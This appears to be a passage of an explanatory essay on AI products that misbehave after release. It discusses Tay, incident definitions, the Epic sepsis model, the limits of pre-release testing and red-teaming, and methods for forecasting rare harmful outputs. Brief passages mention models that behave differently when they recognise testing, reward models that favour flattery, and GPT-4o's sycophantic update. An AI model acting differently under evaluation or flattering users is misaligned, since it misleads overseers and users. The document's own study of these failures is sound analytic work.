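# AI products that behave unexpectedly after release: how they differ from commercial failures and what governance can do

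## What happens when an AI product is released

An AI product is a trained computer model together with the instructions, filters, tools and interface through which people use it. Companies release such products knowing only part of how they will behave, because a model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written in advance. Some products injure, deceive or insult people in ways their makers did not intend or predict. This can happen even when a product sells well, so it is a separate problem from commercial failure.

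An early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft built it as a research project in conversation and aimed it at 18-to-24-year-olds. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay had learned its language from anonymised public data, that it would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people, and that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft had some grounds for confidence, because a sister chatbot, XiaoIce, was already talking with 15 million people in China.

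Within a day Tay was posting that the Holocaust never happened and, as Ingram (2016) reported, using offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* noted that in some cases, but not all, users had asked Tay to repeat the words. Microsoft shut the bot down early on Thursday, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016), and at first said only that it was making adjustments. On Friday the company apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), and took Tay off Twitter for the foreseeable future.

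Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said the bot had been targeted in a "coordinated attack by a subset of people," according to BBC's *Tay*. He also pointed out that XiaoIce had never faced abuse of that kind. Motherboard criticized this explanation, since anyone who had spent time on Twitter knew how much abuse it carried. The criticism seems fair. Microsoft did not foresee the attack, but an attack is unforeseeable only if no reasonable effort could have predicted it.

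### From model to product

Microsoft's Tay denied the Holocaust in 2016, though nobody at the company had programmed it to. The methods for making AI products have changed a great deal since then, but the products' behaviour still comes from data. The steps a company follows to make one today show how this can happen.

The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters (billions of them, in current language models). It feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and has it predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next words more probable. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including legal argument, computer code and racist abuse, because its training text contained all of these. It is not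 yet much use as an assistant, because it may well continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

Further training turns the model into one that answers requests. The developer usually begins by training it to imitate sample conversations with good replies. The next step is training on human preferences, in which people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies. In the standard version, if the scores of two replies differ by *d*, the estimated chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^−*d*). This is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by one and 95% when they differ by three. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far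 from where it started. Many developers also train the model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code.

The reward model used in training is a proxy for the quality of a reply. It reflects what raters tended to prefer in the examples they saw, and people sometimes prefer a confident or flattering reply to a correct one.

To turn a model into a product, a company adds a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the software places before every conversation. The prompt might give the product a name, confine it to questions about banking, or tell it not to offer medical advice. Users normally never see it. The model has learned to mostly follow such instructions, but they do not determine its behavior the way code determines what an ordinary program does.

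Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check what the user sends or what the model produces and block some of it. Developers also filter the training data, which has a different effect, and the case of Tay shows why the distinction matters. Microsoft described Tay's data as "modeled, cleaned and filtered", a description Wyciślik-Wilson treated with some scepticism given the first day's results. Business Insider concluded from the tweets that Microsoft had put no filter on the words Tay could use, though this was an outsider's inference and may have been too strong. The two statements are compatible, because cleaning the data affects what a model learns at the start but doesn't stop it from repeating what a stranger types to it later.

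Tools let the model search the web, run code, send an email or make a purchase, as well as write text. A product that acts in this way is called an agent, and its mistakes can have effects outside the conversation. The interface is the last layer. The same model can be offered through a search box, a voice in a car, or a companion app with a face and a memory of past conversations, and people will ask different things of each and believe the answers to different degrees.

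When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can in principle find the faulty line of code and correct it. An AI model has no such line, because its unwanted replies come from the same parameters as its wanted ones, and researchers can so far trace only part of how those parameters produce a reply. Companies therefore learn what a model does largely by trying it out. They also have to fix it indirectly, by training it further, rewording the system prompt or tightening a filter, and any of these may alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

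A company can usually change how an AI product behaves after selling it, because most AI products run on the company's own servers and the user's phone or browser only passes messages back and forth. The company can replace the model or rewrite the system prompt, and customers then get different behaviour without having installed or agreed to anything new. One change reaches every user at once, which helps when the company is fixing a problem but also means that a bad change spreads just as fast. Models that people download and run on their own machines are the exception, because the developer can publish a better version but can't alter or take back existing copies.

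Tay changed in another way too, since its replies shifted with what users said to it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, allows for this in its definition of an AI system. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, systems differ in their "adaptiveness after deployment". Most chatbots today keep their parameters fixed while they talk to people, though many store notes about a user and use them later.

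### Who is involved

The OECD's monitor, a public website that uses news from around the world to track harm from AI, is itself an AI product and shows how several parties can contribute to one. A news-tracking firm supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and the monitor processes them with three OpenAI models that the OECD did not train. GPT-4o mini, a small model, discards the clusters that look irrelevant. GPT-4o, a larger one, sorts the rest, and o3-mini writes the titles and summaries that visitors read.

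OpenAI is the model developer here. The OECD built the product. It chose the models, set the categories and publishes the results. The users are the officials, researchers and journalists who look things up. The people and companies described in the summaries are third parties, who never chose to have a language model write about them. If o3-mini wrongly named a company as the culprit in a story, that company would suffer the damage without ever having visited the site, and it would not be obvious whether to blame OpenAI's model, the OECD's set-up or a muddled newspaper article. The OECD warns visitors that it does not independently verify the third-party information on the site.

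Each party also sees a different part of the product. The developer knows how it trained the model but may know little about what its customers have built on it. The product company knows its own system prompt and users but largely has to trust the developer about the model. If the developer changes or retires the model, the product may change too, even if the product company has done nothing. Users see the interface, and third parties may not even know that an AI product was involved. For example, an employer's screening software may rank a job applicant's CV near the bottom without the applicant knowing that software was used.

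One company can also fill both roles. Microsoft developed Tay and offered it to the public, and Waymo develops its driving system and operates the driverless taxis that use it.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out an OECD form with 29 items for reporting incidents. One item records whether the person reporting works for the organisation that developed or provided the system, uses the system, or is an "affected stakeholder". Others record the product's name and version and, separately, whether the problem came from the model, its training data or several AI systems interacting. Only seven items are compulsory, and neither the product's name nor the company's is among them. This is sensible, since an injured bystander may not know what the product was, but it also means that a report can meet the form's requirements without identifying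 the product or company, which an investigator would want to know first.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

People who count AI failures do not all count the same things. The OECD's definitions are a good starting point because they are based on a comparison of more than 30 existing frameworks and over 18 months of discussion among experts and governments.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm must fall under at least one of four heads:

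- injury to people or harm to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI incident is an event that has caused harm, and an AI hazard is one that could plausibly do so. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* draws this distinction between actual and potential harm.

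The OECD's four categories of harm are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and hate speech counts as a violation of rights, so Tay produced an incident in the OECD's sense even though it physically injured no one. It still counts even though users provoked it, because Perset and Aranda treat misuse, deliberate or not, as a form of use. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property, so on a literal reading even the damage to Microsoft's own reputation would qualify.

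The OECD's definition of an AI incident does not depend on whether anyone expected the harm. A fraudster who clones a voice to rob a pensioner causes an AI incident even if the voice-cloning product worked as designed. Training a model on someone else's proprietary material can be an incident before any product exists. A count of OECD incidents therefore includes cases in which no product behaved unexpectedly, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a measure of how often products surprise their makers.

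The OECD classes an incident as serious if it involves death, serious harm to health or comparably grave damage in the other categories of harm. The most severe category is the disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious, and the laws that require companies to report incidents do set their own thresholds.

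Near misses cause the most confusion. If a driverless car is on sale with a known defect, the defect is a hazard. If the car runs through a junction and hits nobody, that is a near miss, and if it hits someone, that is an incident. The OECD monitor's entry for August 2026, *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), describes a real example. According to its machine-written summary, a Waymo taxi narrowly avoided a toddler on a pedestrian crossing and nobody was hurt. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, so under their definitions this was not an incident.

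Elsewhere it would count as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection that includes Tay, also covers what it calls near harms. The OECD's earlier *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* used a narrower idea of a near miss, in which circumstance rather than safety measures prevented the harm. Under that wording, the taxi event would count if the child happened to step back, but not if the brakes worked as designed and saved the child. The OECD's 2024 wording drops this condition and includes any event that could have led to an incident.

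Two databases can publish different numbers of incidents for the same month and both be correct if they define "incident" differently, so any count needs to be accompanied by its definition.

### The order of tasks

Anyone who has to handle a product like Tay, or judge how a company handled one, first needs to recognise what sort of failure it is, because sales figures don't measure harm to users or bystanders. They then need to find out why testing before release did not catch the behaviour, and what that implies for deciding when a product may be released at all. After release, somebody has to monitor how the product behaves in use and be able to stop the behaviour or withdraw the product. If an incident occurs, somebody has to investigate it, report it to those entitled to know, and then settle who pays for the harm. The final step is to assess how well any of these measures has worked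 in practice.

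## Telling a harmful failure from a commercial one

Tay was easy to classify as a harmful failure rather than a commercial one, because Microsoft was not selling it and anyone on Twitter could read what it posted. Most failures take longer to classify. A company usually learns within months that a product isn't selling, but it may take years to learn that a product is hurting people, and sales may stay strong the whole time.

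Four questions help to sort one kind of failure from the other.

1. Who bears the loss? In a commercial failure the maker and its investors lose money, its staff may lose their jobs, and each buyer loses roughly what they paid. In a harmful failure the product's behaviour costs a user or bystander something more, such as their health, their liberty or their good name.
2. What signal reveals it? Accounts, returns and bad reviews reveal a commercial failure, and the company collects these anyway. Evidence of harm tends to sit in complaints, medical records, court files or outside research, where somebody has to look for it.
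3. Would falling sales correct it? They will if the people the product hurts can tell what happened and also decide whether to buy it again. A patient doesn't choose the hospital's software, and a job applicant doesn't choose the employer's.
4. Can it be undone? A refund undoes most of a bad purchase. Nothing undoes a death, and an apology only partly undoes a wrongful arrest.

Whether a failure is harmful or commercial depends on who bears the loss. Its urgency depends on whether the harm shows up in the company's accounts, whether falling sales would lead the company to correct it, and whether anyone can reverse it. If none of these is true, waiting for commercial evidence is a mistake. It is better to classify each failure than each product, because one product can fail in several ways.

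### Sales and harm vary separately

Whether a product earns enough to continue and whether it hurts anyone are different facts, so there are four combinations.

| | Little or no harm to users and bystanders | Harm to users or bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Earns enough to continue | Ordinary success | Vioxx, a painkiller |
| Does not earn enough | Humane's AI Pin; Zillow Offers | Theranos's blood tests |

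Theranos, though not an AI company, failed both harmfully and commercially. Karpf recalls in *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* that it sold medical tests to the public using machines that did not work, and that the gamble succeeded for years until regulators shut the company down.

A product that sells well and harms people is the most dangerous of the four, because its maker has the money and the motive to keep selling it, and each new sale exposes someone else to the harm. A successful product can also become harmful suddenly, as ChatGPT did in April 2025 when an update to its GPT-4o model made it flatter users excessively.

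### Humane's AI Pin

Humane, an American start-up, launched the AI Pin in 2024 as a possible alternative to the smartphone. It attached to the wearer's clothes and had no screen, so the wearer controlled it by voice and hand gestures. It cost $699 plus a compulsory $24 a month, and according to SiliconANGLE (2025) it did nothing that most smartphones couldn't. TechRadar's *From the AI Pin to Microsoft Tay* reports that it was often slow to respond and sometimes didn't understand requests.

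Few people bought Humane's Pin. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* cites a figure The Verge got from a company source: about 7,000 Pins were in customers' hands in August 2024. Humane then cut the price to $499. It had been looking for a buyer since May, at a valuation The Decoder put at $750 million to $1 billion.

In February 2025, HP agreed to buy parts of Humane, the startup behind the AI Pin, for $116 million. HP (2025) announced that it was acquiring Humane's software platform, its engineers and more than 300 patents and patent applications, but did not mention the Pin. HP was not taking on the hardware, and Nolan (2025) reported in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* that the product was being retired.

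Ten days after the announcement, on 28 February, the Pins lost their connection to Humane's servers and with it almost all their functions, including calls, messages and the assistant. Tom's Guide's *The Humane AI Pin is officially dead* reported that Humane would give refunds only to customers within 90 days of shipment, including the unused part of their subscriptions.

This was a commercial failure on every count. Investors and buyers bore the loss, reviewers and poor sales revealed it, and the market ended the product within about a year. The buyers' loss could also have been reversed. Consumer Reports calculated that reimbursing 8,000 owners would cost $5.6 million, less than 5% of what HP paid. Humane chose not to reimburse them, which shows that buyers can be left with a permanent loss even when the company could reverse it.

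The fire risk that led Humane to recall the Pin's charging case was a different kind of fault, because a fire can injure someone who never bought the device. Poor sales reduced that danger only by keeping the number of cases small.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that used computer forecasts of house prices to buy homes, renovate them and resell them. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced it would close the business. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

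News reports gave different figures for the loss because Zillow published several. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to get back. The segment containing Zillow Offers lost $381 million before interest, tax and some other costs, and $422 million after most of those costs. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought.

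It also cut about a quarter of its workforce, which Michigan Public put at more than 6,400 people and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) at roughly 8,000. That means about 1,600 to 2,000 people lost their jobs.

Zillow Offers' revenue didn't reveal the problem. It rose to $1.17 billion that quarter, more than six times as much as a year before. That earlier quarter was unusually weak, but revenue over nine months still rose by 88%. Zillow saw the problem only when it compared the prices it had paid for homes with the prices it could now get. Commercial failure therefore doesn't always begin with falling sales, though it does show up somewhere in the accounts.

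Zillow's forecasts were wrong in a way it did not expect, but this was not a harmful failure in the sense used here. Its shareholders and staff bore the losses, while homeowners who sold to it at inflated prices benefited. Zillow could also stop the losses by no longer buying homes. It is less clear how much the forecasting software was to blame, since managers used its forecasts to decide how many homes to buy, and the company at first blamed a labour shortage.

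The same error could have been harmful elsewhere, because the technical fault alone doesn't determine whether a failure is harmful or commercial. If a tax authority had valued people's homes using forecasts that ran too high, the owners would have paid too much tax, while the authority's accounts would have looked healthy.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The model was a commercial success, adopted by hundreds of hospitals.

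In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the Epic Sepsis Model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) noted that the study was retrospective, meaning that the researchers compared past scores with what had happened to the patients.

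A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare reported that the researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's own documentation and related data gave 0.76 to 0.83.

At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Across the 38,455 stays, that works out to nearly 7,000 with an alert, of which about 840 involved sepsis, and about 1,700 sepsis cases with no alert.

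The problem lay partly in how Epic defined sepsis, not simply in its calculations. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's definition differed from the researchers' and relied on billing codes. These codes record what a hospital charged for and are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model could score well partly by detecting the doctor's suspicion.

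*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from outside evaluations that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is quite good.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used a formula with fixed weights, whereas the second combines many decision trees and trains on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had switched. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

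To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the model would catch 60% of cases, so the 60% was their choice, not a finding. At that setting, 13–26% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 7–14% with the old version. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case arising in the next 12 hours. The comparison also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the new version gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

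None of these results shows that the model caused any deaths. Doctors and nurses also look for sepsis, so they may still catch a case the model misses, and the 2026 study was not designed to measure deaths. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model* cites research associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. The first version is best described as a widely sold product that had a serious fault and whose harm has not been measured.

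The four questions show why this took so long to emerge. Hospitals adopted the model, but patients bore the risk. Only someone with the scores, the medical records and the time to compare them could see the fault. Commercial pressure did not correct it quickly either. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic still reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were using the original version.

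### Contract for disappointment, tort for injury

American courts draw a similar line under the economic loss rule. A buyer whose only complaint is that a product performed badly must generally rely on the contract of sale and its warranties. Someone physically injured by the product can sue in tort, the part of civil law that covers wrongs whether or not the people involved have a contract.

The classic statement of this distinction is the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Seely v. White Motor* (1965). The truck Seely bought for his haulage business bounced violently whenever he drove it, and the dealer repeatedly tried and failed to repair it. The court let him recover his payments and lost profits, about $21,000 in all, but only because White Motor had given him a written warranty. Strict liability, which requires a maker to pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody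 was careless, did not cover a truck that only failed to meet its owner's expectations.

In *East River v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied the same idea to supertankers whose turbines had broken down and damaged only themselves. The court held that the companies chartering the ships could not sue in tort, because when a product damages only itself, the buyer has failed to get what they paid for, which is a matter for warranty law. The decision concerned maritime law, but many state courts have followed it.

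The reasoning is that buyers and sellers can negotiate over performance. A haulier can pay more for a truck with a better guarantee, or pay less and accept more risk, but a pedestrian whom the truck might hit cannot negotiate with its maker.

Under this rule, the $699 paid for the Pin is a matter of contract, and a burn from its charging case is a matter of tort. If Epic's sepsis software performed poorly, a hospital would rely on its agreement with Epic, but an injured patient would have no such agreement and would have to sue in tort.

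*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), explains that most losses from faulty software have been financial, such as lost work after a crash, and that courts applying the rule have tended to reject tort claims for them as "pure economic loss". Warranty claims are still possible, but the damages are limited roughly to the value of the sale.

The legal distinction doesn't match the sorting questions perfectly. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. His loss was financial, but he hadn't bought anything and had no warranty. This is plainly a harmful failure by the sorting questions, even though he might have difficulty suing a software supplier.

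### How often new products fail

Managers often repeat that 80% of new products fail. George Castellion and Stephen Markham examined the claim in the *Journal of Product Innovation Management* in 2013 and found that measured failure rates were around 40%. They attributed the persistence of the 80% figure to repetition and self-interest, since a frightening number helps people sell advice on launching products.

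Even 40% is a lot. Commercial failure is a routine risk that companies budget for, and investors spread their money partly because of it.

No comparable rate exists for harmful failures. Incident databases count events, not the share of products that cause them, and nobody has a complete list of AI products from which to calculate that share. The 40% figure doesn't measure how many of the commercially successful 60% hurt someone. Anyone who argues that the market removes bad AI products is relying on evidence about commercial failure.

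### What is special about AI

A sceptic could reply that all of this was true of other products long before AI, such as the painkiller Vioxx. Merck began selling Vioxx in the United States in 1999, and by 2003 the drug's annual sales were about $2.5 billion. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial found that patients taking it had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at about twice the rate of patients taking a placebo. The difference emerged after 18 months of use.

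The four questions apply unchanged to Vioxx. Patients bore the loss, which did not show in the sales figures. An individual patient or doctor could hardly have detected it either, because heart attacks are common among people who take no painkillers. A trial in 2000 had already found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients taking it.

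So the sceptic is right about the sorting. AI does make the later tasks harder, in ways that differ from case to case.

One reason is that people can use many AI products for almost anything. Merck knew roughly how patients would use a tablet, even if doctors sometimes prescribed it for other conditions, whereas a chatbot's developer can't list the questions people will ask. In *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, Chanda and Banerjee (2022) describe how someone asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, how many eyes a foot has, and it answered two. The mistake was harmless, but few testers would have thought of the question. Narrower products have the same problem if they operate in varied enough settings. Chanda and Banerjee consider it unrealistic to expect developers of driverless vehicles to anticipate most unusual situations on the road.

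Changes after sale also make evidence go out of date. Vioxx tablets were the same in 2004 as in 1999, so five years of evidence applied to one drug. With an AI product, evidence about one version may not hold for the next. The sepsis model is a mild case, with two versions in use at once and the newer one trained separately at each hospital. At the four sites in the 2026 study, the score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a score of 30 could be cause for alarm at one hospital but not at another.

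Finally, a bad update can reach every user at once, whereas Vioxx reached patients one prescription at a time over several years. Also, when doctors work independently, one may catch what another misses, but hospitals that rely on the same model may all miss the same kind of patient. The wide spread in the sepsis results suggests that this effect has limits, because hospitals using the same software still differ in their patients, records and habits.

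### Products that do not work

Public debate about AI tends to assume that the products do what their sellers claim. Raji and colleagues call this the functionality assumption, and they argue that many harms come from products that simply don't work. They started from a public collection of more than 800 AI controversies, compiled largely by journalists, and picked out 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the causes into four groups:

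- tasks that no system could do, such as detecting criminality from a face
- engineering failures, such as an Idaho formula for disability assistance, whose builders had to discard two-thirds of their records because of errors
- failures after deployment, when users or conditions differ from what the designers planned for
- failures of communication, when sellers exaggerate what a product can do

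Many products like these don't disappear as quickly as the AI Pin did, and the cases suggest this is because they harm people other than their buyers. Landlords buy tenant-screening reports, but an applicant, Davone Jackson, lost the chance of low-income housing because RealPage's software attached a false arrest record to him. He spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Police forces buy facial recognition, but Robert Williams spent time under arrest because of a false match. The buyers may never learn of an error, or may not suffer enough from it to stop using the product.

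Raji and colleagues seem right to conclude that regulators can often use existing laws on misleading claims and unsafe goods to act against AI products that don't work. These products have few benefits to weigh against their harms, whereas people can reasonably disagree about the balance for a product that works.

The study can't establish how common such failures are, because journalists choose stories that interest them and the researchers kept only cases that involved a failure of the technology. The cases also end in 2021, before chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people. However, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) adopted the same classification for newer, general-purpose systems. It warned that people may rely on these systems too heavily, and that testers struggle to say definitively what the systems can do.

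Products that work as designed can still cause harm. Karpf's example is Apple's AirTag, a small tracker for finding lost keys, which stalkers began slipping into women's bags. An investigator who checks only whether a product met its specification would miss this kind of failure.

### What "unforeseen" can mean

Companies often describe a harmful failure as unforeseen. The word covers three different situations, and which one applies affects how much the company is to blame.

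Some failures are unknowable, meaning that no reasonable effort before release would have predicted them. Clear examples are hard to find, partly because the details of an accident are always more surprising than its general type. Chanda and Banerjee describe a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that stopped for a reversing lorry, stayed where it was and got scraped. The shuttle did not sound its horn, and the attendant on board could not easily do so or move it, because company policy kept the manual controls locked in a storage compartment. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that encounter, but it was easy to foresee that an attendant might need the controls.

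Other failures could have been found earlier, but nobody looked for them. Tay was one, by Microsoft's account. According to TechRadar, Peter Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this specific attack. The first sepsis model was another. The Michigan researchers checked it using records that a hospital already held, so Epic or any customer with similar records could have run much the same check earlier. The stalkers' use of AirTags was also knowable, and Karpf thinks most people outside the design team would have spotted the danger at once.

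Somebody knew about the remaining failures and accepted them, so strictly speaking they are not unforeseen, though a company may still describe them that way. Raji and colleagues report that New York's transport authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. On their account, Amazon also sold its facial recognition service, Rekognition, knowing that the confidence setting mattered. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used the service at its default setting to compare members of Congress with police mugshots, and it falsely matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that police should use a stricter setting of 95% or 99%. But it had promoted the service with settings of 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise them was in manuals that users didn't read.

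A failure can move from one group to another as evidence accumulates. Until the Michigan study in June 2021, a hospital using the first sepsis model could say that it had not known about the problem. A hospital that kept using the model after that was deciding to accept a known risk. That decision might be defensible, since the old version had an AUC of 0.84 at one site in the 2026 study, but only if the hospital had checked its own results. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing this.

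The answer also depends on whose knowledge we consider. Epic, a hospital and a nurse each knew different things about the same alert. Courts consider a related question, whether the harm was foreseeable, when they decide who pays. An investigator needs dated evidence from each party, such as test plans, complaints and reports about similar products, to establish what that party knew and when. A company that never looked for problems will have few documents showing that it knew of them, so the investigator also has to work out what a competent tester would have tried.

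## Why tests before release miss some behaviour

An investigator needs to know what testing can and can't find to judge what a competent tester would have tried. Before a release, a company typically gives the new model thousands of prompts, and people or other programs grade the replies. Some prompts are ordinary requests, and others come from testers who try to provoke bad replies, which is called red-teaming.

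Tests before release can miss a behaviour for five reasons. The behaviour may be too rare to appear during testing, or it may depend on inputs that the testers never tried. It may appear without anyone measuring it. The tools, instructions or data around the model may differ from those in the test. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Rare behaviour

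Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. If *p* is the chance of this per conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test of 10,000 conversations therefore has about a 1% chance of showing it, and the company would have to test about 3 million for a 95% chance. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot after release, it will give dangerous advice about 100 times a day.

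Companies have usually run *n* tests without a failure and want to know how high the true failure rate, *p*, could still be. The 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% and solving for *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Test conversations | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour | Upper bound on the rate if nothing goes wrong | Daily cases at that bound, with 100 million conversations a day |
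|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the test conversations are a random sample of the real ones and the graders notice every failure. If the graders miss half of the failures, the company needs twice as many conversations.

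Red-teaming can find some failures that other tests miss, because testers deliberately try to provoke them. But a failure that takes an expert a week to provoke may never happen to an ordinary user, so red-teaming gives little idea of how often a behaviour will occur.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test that records only whether each reply was acceptable doesn't show how likely a harmful reply is. Chatbots usually vary their replies, so a prompt that gets a refusal in a test might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test had not yet shown. Most of them worked at the AI developer Anthropic. Their method has five steps.

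1. Collect a sample of prompts, say 1,000, of the kind the developer expects after release.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The direct way is to generate many replies and count. A cheaper way is to calculate the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
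4. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, find *S*, the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. The statistics of extreme values suggests that log *S* should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so fit a line to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* would reach, where *n* is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert that score back into a probability.

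Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10^6 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line means assuming that the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

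The developer can also estimate the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once. If each of *n* prompts gets one reply, this is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which is the earlier formula with a different probability for each prompt. This chance can be high even if no single prompt reliably produces the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each that asked how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across four Claude models, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close.

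A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, did worse. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates matter most because they make a product look safer than it is. The line's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. Most forecasts were much closer than that, so a minority must have had much larger errors.

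Those experiments mostly measured the chance of one exact answer. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues generated whole replies and counted those that contained a key word from the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These are good results for such a hard problem, but not good enough to certify a product as safe. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Each forecast is also based on only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can distort it. Above all, the method assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as the developer used in the test. That may not be true, particularly of users trying to get round the product's safeguards.

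### Inputs the testers did not try

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, and opened it to a selected group of testers. Within days, some of them published very strange conversations with the chatbot.

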